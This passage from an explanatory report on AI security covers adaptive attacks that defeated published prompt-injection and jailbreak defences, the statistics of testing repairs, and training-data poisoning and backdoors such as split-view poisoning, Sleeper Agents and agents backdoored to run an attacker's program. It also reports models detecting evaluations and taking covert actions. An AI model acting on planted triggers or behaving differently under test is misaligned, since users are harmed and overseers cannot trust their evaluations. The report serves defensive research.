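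Mądry-style adversarial training is the main exception. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that it still holds up in adaptive tests but scales poorly to large models and doesn't protect against other kinds of change to the input.

### The same test for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that designers of language-model defences were repeating the early mistakes. Most tested their work on a fixed list of old jailbreaks or injections. The researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences with methods that learn from failed attempts. These attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

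They tested seven of the defences with several models on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office jobs. The figures below are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The standard attack is a fixed text that comes with the benchmark.

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed | Standard attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | 75% | 28% | 99% |
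| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 39% | 0% | 71% |

Most adaptive attacks get past MELON and PIGuard, even though both look perfect against the standard attack. A buyer who saw only the standard-attack results would not know about this weakness.

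The other five defences did no better. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2 percent, but the adaptive attack raised it to 96 percent. StruQ, which uses similar training, failed in every case. Data Sentinel, a detector whose designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, also failed in every case. The other two defend against jailbreaks. RPO, an optimised safety prompt, failed 98 percent of the time, and Circuit Breakers, a training method, failed every time.

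Keeping a defence secret helped only a little. With Llama 3.3 70B, attacks got past the MELON defence 76 percent of the time when the attacking program had no information about it, and 95 percent when the program had its design.

The researchers also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and more than 500 people took part. For every challenge, at least one person found an attack that worked. Both the people and the automated search attempted 29 of the same scenarios. The search succeeded in 69 percent of them, and the people as a group succeeded in all of them.

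The test conditions favoured the attacker. The search had up to 800 attempts per scenario, with access to the filter's confidence scores and no account suspensions. A real fraudster sending invoices to an insurer would have fewer attempts and learn less from each. The researchers accept this because they wanted to test whether the defences work at all, rather than measure how hard they are to break.

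### Defences that have held up better

The choice of model made more difference than most of the defences. The standard attack never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, but the adaptive search succeeded 75 percent of the time with no defence and 47 percent with spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise these rates too.

Newer models have better scores, such as the 2 percent attack success rate within 15 attempts that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 5, but 15 attempts may be too few. Half of the successful searches against GPT-5 Mini without a defence needed 58 attempts or more, so a test that stopped at 15 would have missed most of them. The comparison is rough, since attacks that experts have already refined may need fewer attempts than a search that starts from scratch.

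Anthropic's latest filters for weapons questions have held up better against people trying to break them, but they cover only a few subjects.

Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their tests because the attacks were bound to fail in most of their chosen scenarios. These designs fix the agent's plan before it reads an invoice, so their protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack. In that respect they are more like Django's check than a filter.

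Progress on defending against adversarial images has been slow. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* finds no defence that is practical for large models, provably secure and robust against the attacks that matter for commercial systems.

### What hardening costs

Hardening an image classifier usually makes it less accurate, as it did for the one Lohn and Hoffman cite. In Cohen and colleagues' results, the guarantee that covered the largest changes to a photograph came with the lowest accuracy on unaltered photographs. Ilyas and colleagues' account would predict this, since hardening stops a classifier from using features that help it.

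The loss of accuracy may not be inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues also describe artificial data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, although ordinary training doesn't find it. In Goodfellow and colleagues' early experiment, adversarial training slightly reduced the error rate on unaltered digits, from 0.94 to 0.84 percent. Classifying digits is easy, though, and the trade-off has persisted on harder tasks.

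In language models, the side effects of a repair are unfinished tasks and refusals of harmless requests. Adding PIGuard, the filter that resisted attacks best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, cut the share of completed tasks from 74 to 39 percent. Many of the successful injections read like ordinary office messages, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block real messages.

When attacks are rare, even a filter with a low false-alarm rate can flag far more honest inputs than attacks. Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 invoices a month, ten of which contain hidden instructions, and its filter catches nine of them but also flags 2 percent of the honest invoices. Employees would have to check about 209 invoices to find the nine bad ones. If the insurer made the filter stricter to catch the tenth, employees would have even more invoices to check.

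### Whether raising the attacker's cost is enough

Defenders of these methods reply that conventional security often only makes attacks harder. Sinha and colleagues make this point about Spectre and BGP, which engineers manage without a complete fix. On this view, a filter that stops most attackers is worth having even if an expert can beat it. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, and call filters a useful but limited layer that blocks unsophisticated attacks.

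The strength of this reply depends on how much the cost rises. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search typically needed 13 attempts to find a working attack with no defence, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard, counting only the scenarios in which it succeeded. At one cent per attempt, PIGuard raises the price from 13 cents to 46 cents, which is too little to deter a fraudster with a claim worth several hundred dollars. PIGuard also stopped the search altogether in 29 percent of scenarios, but the fraudster can then try a different trick.

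Encryption also relies on attacks being too expensive, but Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence doesn't belong in the same category if a cluster of rented chips can break it in a day. Spectre and BGP are also exceptions in conventional security. After the repair to Django, an attacker could not get an unlisted joining word past the check, however much they spent.

### What would settle the question

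A convincing test would compare a system before and after its repair. Independent attackers would receive the full design of both versions, as Nasr and colleagues recommend for human testers. The organisers would raise the attackers' budget $b$ in steps and record at each step $S(b)$, the share of forbidden goals the attackers have reached. They would also measure how many ordinary tasks each version completes, since a system that refuses everything would otherwise pass.

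If the repair only makes attacks harder, $S(b)$ will rise later for the repaired version than for the original but eventually reach about the same level. If the repair has removed the weakness, $S(b)$ will stay near zero as the budget grows. The organisers would need to bring in new people and new methods whenever the curve levels off. Nasr and colleagues' search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts, but people then broke the scenarios where it had failed.

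A flat curve would be evidence that the system is secure, but not proof, because a test can miss an attack that works. Cryptographers trust their best ciphers on similar evidence, after many capable people have tried and failed for years to break them. If a general defence against prompt injection survived that kind of scrutiny and still let the assistant do its job, it would be reasonable to call it a repair.

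## Can a repair be tested when the same input gives different outputs?

Django's developers can run their regression test once, because the repaired code rejects the word "evil" every time. An insurer's repaired claims assistant may refuse to pay a fraudulent invoice on Monday and pay the same invoice on Tuesday. The insurer can still test the repair by measuring how often it fails, but measuring a low failure rate takes hundreds or thousands of runs. Engineers can also remove most of the variation. This slows the model, though the slowdown has shrunk sharply since 2025. But a model that always treats the same invoice the same way can still be wrong about an invoice that nobody tested.

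### Four reasons why answers vary

Most of the variation is deliberate. The software draws each token at random, with odds that depend on the model's scores and the temperature. Suppose the assistant has read a fraudulent invoice and is about to write "refuse", "ask" or "approve", which have scores of 4, 3 and 1.

| Temperature | "refuse" | "ask" | "approve" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 33% | 12% |
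| 1 | 71% | 26% | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At a temperature of zero, the software takes the token with the highest score. In this example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes wrong approvals much rarer without changing the model or its scores. On an invoice where "approve" had the highest score, the same change would make wrong approvals more common. A tester comparing two versions of a model therefore has to use the same temperature for both.

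Customers can't always choose the temperature. OpenAI's interface rejects the setting for its reasoning models and DeepSeek's ignores it, according to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026). Even at temperature zero, answers may vary, as Anthropic warns in its documentation. *The Great Pretender* (2026) sent each prompt ten times to each of two Anthropic models at temperature zero. The replies were identical 98.5 percent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

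The variation at temperature zero starts with rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008 and round that to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a model's scores come from an enormous number of additions, so a different order can still change the last digits. This rarely matters when one token scores far above the rest, but when two are almost tied, it can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the reply may then differ.

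*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows that in language models the order changes mainly because the load on the server varies. Many engineers had assumed that it changes because the parts of a chip work in parallel and finish at unpredictable times. But when the company's researchers repeated the same multiplication on a chip 1,000 times, every result was identical.

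A server saves time by processing many customers' requests together in a batch, and it arranges the additions to suit the size of the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four numbers to add and two processors. If there is only one request, the first processor computes $a+b$, the second computes $c+d$, and the chip adds the two results. With four requests, there is enough work to keep both processors busy, so a single processor handles each request and adds its four numbers in order. The insurer's invoice may therefore get a different answer depending on how many other customers are using the server. In *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), changing only the load on a server changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 mathematics problems.

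Besides server load, reusing stored calculations can also change the output. If a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, many servers reuse the stored calculations for that text and process only the remaining tokens. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studies how this affects replies even when requests arrive one at a time.

Finally, the vendor may change the model or the system around it without telling anyone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months. They found 36 likely changes at six of the ten providers, a little more than one per hosted model per year. Some may have been changes to hardware or software rather than to the weights, but either kind can invalidate an old test result. Vendors can also miss such changes. According to *Token-Efficient Change Detection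 in LLM APIs* by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded up to 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, and nobody identified them for weeks.

### A thousand answers to one question

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect of batching by giving Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

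The researchers then replaced the code that does the additions with batch-invariant versions, which add a request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. All 1,000 replies were identical.

A fixed order can't suit every batch size, so it slows the model down. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved version.

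Two widely used open-source programs for running models, SGLang and vLLM, have since added the method as an option. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34 percent in SGLang and recommended the option mainly for debugging and reproducing results. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still listed the option as beta in November 2026. The slowdown can be much worse on a busy server. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one customer in a batch needed a repeatable answer, the output speed of the whole batch fell by more than half.

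The slowdown from making outputs repeatable has shrunk since then. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model whose developers wrote batch-invariant code for both training and use, and reports minimal overhead. Xin and colleagues kept the fast code and fixed only the few choices through which the batch affects the order of addition. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing repeatable modes. These are the developers' own measurements, but if others confirm them, speed will soon be a weak reason for leaving a model's outputs unrepeatable.

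The main motive for this work was stable reinforcement learning, not security. In this kind of training, one program usually generates the model's replies and another calculates how to adjust the weights. If the two round numbers differently, training can collapse, as it did in one of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes making the two programs' results match bit for bit.

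Batch-invariant code makes the arithmetic repeatable. To make the random draws repeatable too, the operator has to fix the seed, the number from which the software generates them. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) separates these two remedies, which people often confuse. With both in place, even a model at a temperature of 1 gives the same reply to the same input each time.

The guarantee also applies to only one setup. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical results when the type of chip, the software, the number format and the division of work between chips stayed the same. A major update to the software that does the arithmetic shifted the model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent. A vendor that upgrades its servers may therefore be unable to reproduce an earlier test. Customers also depend on the vendor to offer a repeatable mode.

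### What a clean test proves

Suppose the insurer runs its repaired assistant $n$ times and it never pays a fraudulent claim. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5 percent of the time is the solution of

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

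If a repaired system completes 300 test runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is 1 percent. Lowering that bound to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs without a failure.

A failure rate of 1 percent is a problem if attackers can keep trying. Over $k$ independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k,$$

so at 1 percent per attempt an attacker has a 63 percent chance of succeeding within 100. A test with 300 clean runs is consistent with a system that most persistent attackers can beat.

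Showing that a repair made a difference takes more runs than showing that failures are fairly rare. Suppose the old version failed 2 percent of the time and the new one fails 1 percent of the time. The usual standard is 5 percent significance, so that a useless repair would appear to make a difference only 5 percent of the time, and 80 percent power, so that the test would detect a real improvement of this size 80 percent of the time. The number of runs needed for each version is then about

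$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = 7.84\times\frac{0.0196+0.0099}{0.0001} \approx 2{,}300$$

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. A repair that halves the rate from 20 to 10 percent needs only about 200 runs per version, but one that halves it from 0.2 to 0.1 percent needs about 23,500. The better a model already is, the harder it is to show that a repair improved it.

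At one cent per run, testing each version 2,300 times would cost $46. Collecting thousands of different, realistic invoices and checking what the assistant did with each one would cost more.

### When attempts are not independent

An impatient tester might take 30 invoices and run each one ten times. That makes 300 runs, but ten runs of the same invoice tend to give similar results, so they carry less information than ten different invoices. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

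$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of runs per invoice and $\rho$ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 300 runs give as much information as about 55 independent runs, and the upper bound after a clean test is roughly 5.5 percent instead of 1 percent. If the model is fully repeatable, $\rho$ is 1 and the repeats add no information, so the insurer has effectively run 30 tests, one per invoice.

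Dependence also affects the attacker's chances. A failure rate of 1 percent could mean that every fraudulent invoice works one time in 100, or that one invoice in 100 always works and the others never do. In the second case, a fraudster gains nothing by resending the same invoice. One who sends 100 different invoices has the same 63 percent chance as before of getting at least one through, and can then reuse any that works. An average rate doesn't distinguish between these cases, so testers should also report results for each prompt.

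Measured success rates rise with repeated attempts, but usually more slowly than they would if the attempts were independent. In the test of Opus 4.6 as a computer-using agent, attacks succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on a single attempt. If attempts were independent, the success rate would have reached 86 percent after ten, but it was 78.6 percent after 200, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others.

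Hughes, Price and colleagues studied the same growth over a wider range in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024). They sent models many slightly altered copies of forbidden requests and counted a request as answered if the model answered any copy. The share of requests answered rose steadily with the number of copies and reached 89 percent for GPT-4o at 10,000 copies. The models are old, but the method is still useful because the rise was regular enough for the researchers to forecast the success rate for many attempts from the results of fewer. A developer could make the same kind of forecast for a repaired model instead of reporting only the results of the first few attempts.

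The formula also doesn't account for real attackers learning from their failures, as in adaptive attacks, which may make each attempt more likely to succeed than the last.

### Whether randomness is the real obstacle

People often list non-determinism among the reasons AI systems can't be patched. One way to check this is to imagine that the insurer's assistant runs on batch-invariant code with a fixed seed, so that it always gives the same reply to the same prompt. One run would then be enough to learn what it does with a particular invoice.

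But the fraudster can change a word, and the new invoice may get a different result. There are about $10^{470}$ possible texts of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so nobody can test them all. Django's developers haven't tested every joining word either, but they can see from the code that the check treats all unlisted words alike. Nobody can draw a similar conclusion about invoices from a model's weights.

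Testing a repeatable model on random invoices gives a bound on the share that fool it, but the bound holds only for invoices drawn the same way as the test set. If one invoice in a million fools the model, a test of 300 random invoices will almost certainly miss the weakness, and a fraudster doesn't choose invoices at random. Similarly, some of Pérez-Acle's gatekeepers were nearly always right about random programs but wrong about a program written to defeat them.

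Image classifiers support the same conclusion. An ordinary classifier uses no randomness and normally gives the same photograph the same label, yet attackers have fooled such classifiers since 2013. Randomised smoothing, one of the few defences with a proof, works by adding random noise.

Conventional software can also be non-deterministic. In a race condition, a program fails only when two of its operations happen in an unlucky order, which may be once in a million runs. Such flaws are hard to reproduce, but an engineer who finds one can add a lock that forces the operations to take turns, and can then argue that the unlucky order is no longer possible. That argument is better evidence that the repair works than any number of clean runs.

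Non-determinism therefore makes repairs harder to verify but doesn't explain why they are incomplete. Removing it also has a drawback, because an attack that works once against a repeatable model works every time. Repeatability mainly helps engineers, who can reproduce a reported failure exactly, trace what happened inside the model and confirm that a change to the system prompt, rather than server load, produced a different answer.

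### Regression tests with rates and thresholds

A regression test for a model has to allow for changes in wording. Even if a model always gives the same output for the same input, light fine-tuning may slightly change many of its replies without making them worse. A test that compares replies word for word would raise many false alarms. Developers instead define what counts as a failure, such as approving a forged invoice, then run a fixed set of prompts and compare the failure rate with a threshold.

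With too few runs, the insurer would often reject repairs that work. To be 95 percent confident that failures are below 1 percent, it can require 300 runs with no failures, but an assistant that fails 0.2 percent of the time would have only a 55 percent chance of passing. Allowing up to four failures in 1,000 runs gives the same confidence, and that assistant would pass about 95 percent of the time.

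A test becomes less reliable if developers can repeat it after a failure. An assistant that fails 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, but if its developer can repeat the 300-run test up to ten times, the chance of passing at least once is about 40 percent. Chen and colleagues' AI agents exploited repeated testing in the same way when they resubmitted unchanged models. The developer should set the number of runs and attempts before testing begins.

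The insurer also has to check that the repair did no damage elsewhere. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small test can miss even a large difference. In an equivalence test, the tester instead names the largest acceptable difference and concludes that the two versions are equivalent only if the data rule out anything larger in either direction. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, used this kind of test to compare results at temperature zero with results at the default temperature.

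For side effects, the insurer needs to test only whether the repaired assistant refuses more honest invoices, since a decrease would not be a problem. Suppose the old version wrongly refuses 5 percent of honest invoices. To rule out an increase of 1 percentage point, with a 5 percent chance of error and 80 percent power, the insurer would need about 5,900 honest invoices for each version. Testing for side effects can therefore take more work than testing the repair.

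With a hosted model, testing has to continue after release. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes a travel assistant instructed to offer non-stop flights first. It does so for months, then occasionally ignores the instruction after the vendor quietly updates the model. No error message appears, and the company notices only when satisfaction scores fall. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) recommends tracking the replies, for example their length and similarity to earlier ones, because ordinary monitoring counts only crashes and errors.

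Detecting that something has changed costs much less than running a large test set every hour. Some vendors report the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Chauvin and colleagues' first method sends a single letter as a prompt several times, averages those probabilities and compares them with earlier averages. In laboratory tests, it could detect as little as one step of fine-tuning. Checking a model hourly for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices.

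The second method works when the vendor returns only text. It looks for prompts where the two most likely next tokens have almost the same probability. To find them, it sends random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce different answers. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break such a near-tie, so one of the two answers disappears. This makes the near-ties that cause unpredictable replies the best place to look for a change.

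Neither method shows whether a change was good or bad, or whether an old flaw has come back. The insurer could use either method to monitor for changes and rerun its full set of fraudulent and honest invoices whenever it detects one.

### Tests that models recognise

All these calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in a test as in service. That assumption may not hold if models can tell when they are being tested, which Needham, Edkins and colleagues examined in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed models transcripts of tests and real conversations and asked how likely each was to be a test. When a test was compared with a real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro had given the test the higher rating about 83 percent of the time. People did so 92 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent.

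A model that recognises a test can behave differently because of it, as Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to stop taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from its user, and the rate in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. But the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made such reasoning more common, and increased when they made it less common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use, and running more of the same tests would not show how much.

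Conventional software can also behave differently when it is being tested. The engine software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted. Investigators could eventually find the code responsible, whereas a model has no separate piece of code for recognising tests.

The best available remedy is to make tests hard to distinguish from real work. The insurer could hide fraudulent instructions in copies of real invoices and connect the assistant to a payment system that responds normally but sends no money. The insurer could also compare the assistant's decisions in the test with a sample of its decisions in real use. If the assistant flags honest invoices much more often in the test, the test is probably too easy to recognise.

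### What would make a repair verifiable

To let outsiders check a repair without taking its word for it, a vendor could temporarily keep the old version available beside the new one, each under a fixed name, so that testers can run both on the same invoices. It could also announce the threshold and the number of runs before the test, and let an independent group, including people trying to break the repair, choose prompts the developers have never seen.

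A repeatable mode would make a vendor's test results exactly reproducible, which today's published success rates are not. If the vendor disclosed the seeds and the exact setup, a second laboratory with access to the model could rerun the test and should get identical replies. Any difference would show that the vendor had used a different model or setup, or had edited the record. An auditor could do this under a confidentiality agreement, so the vendor would not have to publish its weights.

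This would verify a failure rate for one version against one group of attackers. Proving that a failure can't happen requires reasoning about every possible input, which is currently practical only for the simpler parts of the system. No amount of testing can prove that the insurer's model will refuse every forged invoice. But an engineer can read the payment system's code and confirm that no reply from the model can release more than $500 without an employee's approval.

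## Can poisoned training data be kept out or undone?

The insurer could run thousands of test invoices and still miss a backdoor, because a backdoored model behaves normally until its trigger appears. An attacker may have planted it years earlier by putting text where a developer would later collect it. Developers can reliably keep such text out only when they have a trusted copy to compare against, and no such copy exists for most web text. Specialised methods have found or weakened planted backdoors in small and medium-sized models, but no method can certify that a model has none.

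### Where the text comes from

Most language models learn largely from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), it supplies 97 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training set. Programs filter the pages for language, quality and repetition, but people read almost none of them. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 1,500 years to read 260 billion tokens, and commercial training sets are far larger.

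A further problem is that many image collections contain only captions and web addresses, because copyright, privacy or storage costs prevent the maintainer from distributing the pictures. Each developer then downloads the pictures from whoever controls those addresses at the time.

### Pages that change and edits timed to a snapshot

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed how an attacker could exploit this delay, in an attack they call split-view poisoning. When a domain name expires, anyone who buys it can change the pictures that a collection links to there. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01 percent of the pictures in either of two popular collections, LAION-400M (about 41,000 pictures) or COYO-700M (about 75,000), for $60 a year.

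The researchers bought some expired domains, served no pictures from them and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To measure the possible damage, they replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 percent, and trained an image model on it. In 60 percent of trials, the model gave a target picture the wrong label that the researchers had chosen. They also checked two of the collections and found no signs that anyone had carried out this attack.

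Carlini and colleagues also described an attack on Wikipedia called frontrunning. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia takes twice a month. A malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in it permanently. The researchers could predict, to within about half an hour, when Wikipedia would copy most articles. They estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 percent of English articles, although limits on rapid editing would probably have made the real figure lower.

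Split-view poisoning has a conventional fix. The maintainer publishes a hash of each picture, and the download program discards any picture that doesn't match. Six collections now come with hashes, and the most popular download program can check them, but three collections released after the paper first appeared came without them. The check also discards pictures that someone has only resized. Of 3.3 million pictures in a 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million matched the originals, so a developer who ran the check would lose over 60 percent of the surviving pictures.

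For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or waiting a day so that moderators' corrections could be included in the snapshot. They estimated that moderators undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90 percent within a day. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

These fixes depend on a trusted original or a trusted moderator, and Common Crawl has neither. A hash of a page that was already poisoned would only confirm that the poisoned version hasn't changed.

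### How much planted text reaches a training set

Many websites let strangers add text through a comment section. Graf and colleagues estimated how often such text would end up in a training set. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4 percent of them. They then put test comments into saved copies of those pages and ran the copies through the software used to build Dolma 3. Text extraction kept 71.9 percent of the comments, and 5.5 percent of those passed the filters:

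$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

About one attempt in 750 would therefore succeed. The filters screen for poor writing rather than hostile intent, so the planted comments survived about as often as genuine ones. Advertisements never got through, because the text that crawlers save doesn't include their content.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In tests, rewriting removed gibberish, but about two thirds of planted false claims survived.

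The estimate applies to one open set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones. It may also be too high because the researchers posted nothing on real websites, some of which block automated comments.

### The 250-document result

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set, aiming to make the model write gibberish whenever a prompt contained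 a trigger phrase.

One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest training set was

$$\frac{250\times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016,$$

or 0.00016 percent. For the smallest model, trained on the usual amount of text for its size, the share was 0.0035 percent. If the share had been what mattered, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents. A developer who collects more text therefore gives attackers more places to plant documents without increasing the number they need.

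At Graf and colleagues' rate, an attacker would need to comment on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into a training set. They consider this feasible with automated posting.

The experiment has important limits. Gibberish does little harm, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. Commercial models have more than 13 billion weights and go through extensive fine-tuning that the tested models did not. In a separate test, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

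Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data so that a trigger made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples they needed. The planted behaviour was harmful this time, but an attacker would need access to fine-tuning data, which developers control much more closely than web text.

### Whether clean training washes the poison out

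Follow-up experiments in 2026 disagree on whether poison from the web survives fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues trained models to favour one company over a competitor, for example Boeing over Airbus. When poison made up 0.1 percent of the training tokens, it raised the preference for the favoured company by about 19 percentage points in a model with 1.3 billion weights. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced this to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, with 65 million weights, 7.4 of 18.6 points remained, so the effect faded more in larger models.

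*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for a more dangerous behaviour. The researchers trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from an attacker's server. The table shows the share of requests for which the agent did so at least once in 32 attempts.

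| Model size | Trigger is a rare string | Trigger is an ordinary kind of file path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

The ordinary trigger is especially worrying because it can appear in a user's own request, so the attacker never has to contact the agent. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests and almost never ran the malicious command without the trigger.

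The disagreement may be due to differences in the behaviours tested. Clean fine-tuning can shift a model's general preferences, but the clean data contains nothing about a secret trigger, so it doesn't train the model to respond differently to one. Nobody has tested both behaviours in the same models, so this is only a guess.

Hu and colleagues' results also show that 250 documents are not enough for every attack. Their main experiments used about 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500 and the rare string, the largest model ran the command for only 1.4 percent of requests, even with 32 attempts at each, and that figure comes from a single training run. Planting a harmful action that survives fine-tuning seems much harder than planting gibberish. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but they couldn't afford to test any.

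### From "Sleeper Agents" to scanners

Ordinary safety training may not remove backdoors. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave helpfully except when a trigger appeared. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in tests but kept the bad behaviour.

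*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that some of the triggers looked ordinary, such as the current year in a system prompt. A filter for strange strings would not catch them. But Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors directly, through fine-tuning, and tested standard safety training rather than methods designed to remove backdoors.

Specialised methods have since done better. Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, looks for backdoors without being given the trigger or the planted behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner had more trouble when the planted behaviour varied, recovering a working trigger for most but not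 all of six models trained to write insecure code.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 13.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds inputs related to a backdoor's trigger. For a model whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment", it produced phrases about being deployed. None of them set off the backdoor, but they would help an investigator narrow the search. Another model's trigger was a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character.

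*Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes progress on removing backdoors with latent adversarial training. This resembles Mądry and colleagues' method but searches for the worst change to the model's activations instead of the input, so it can provoke bad behaviour even when the triggering prompt is unknown. A targeted version improved backdoor removal in the models tested. Neither this method nor the scanner can certify that a model is clean.

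### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Better scanners cannot find every possible backdoor, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company wants to sell a secret service that gets any rejected application approved by changing a few insignificant digits.

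In one construction, the company adds a check for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce, to the model. If some digits of an application form a valid signature of the rest, the model reverses its decision. As long as the signature scheme is secure, people who don't have the key and can only send the model inputs and see its outputs can't find even one application on which this model and the original differ.

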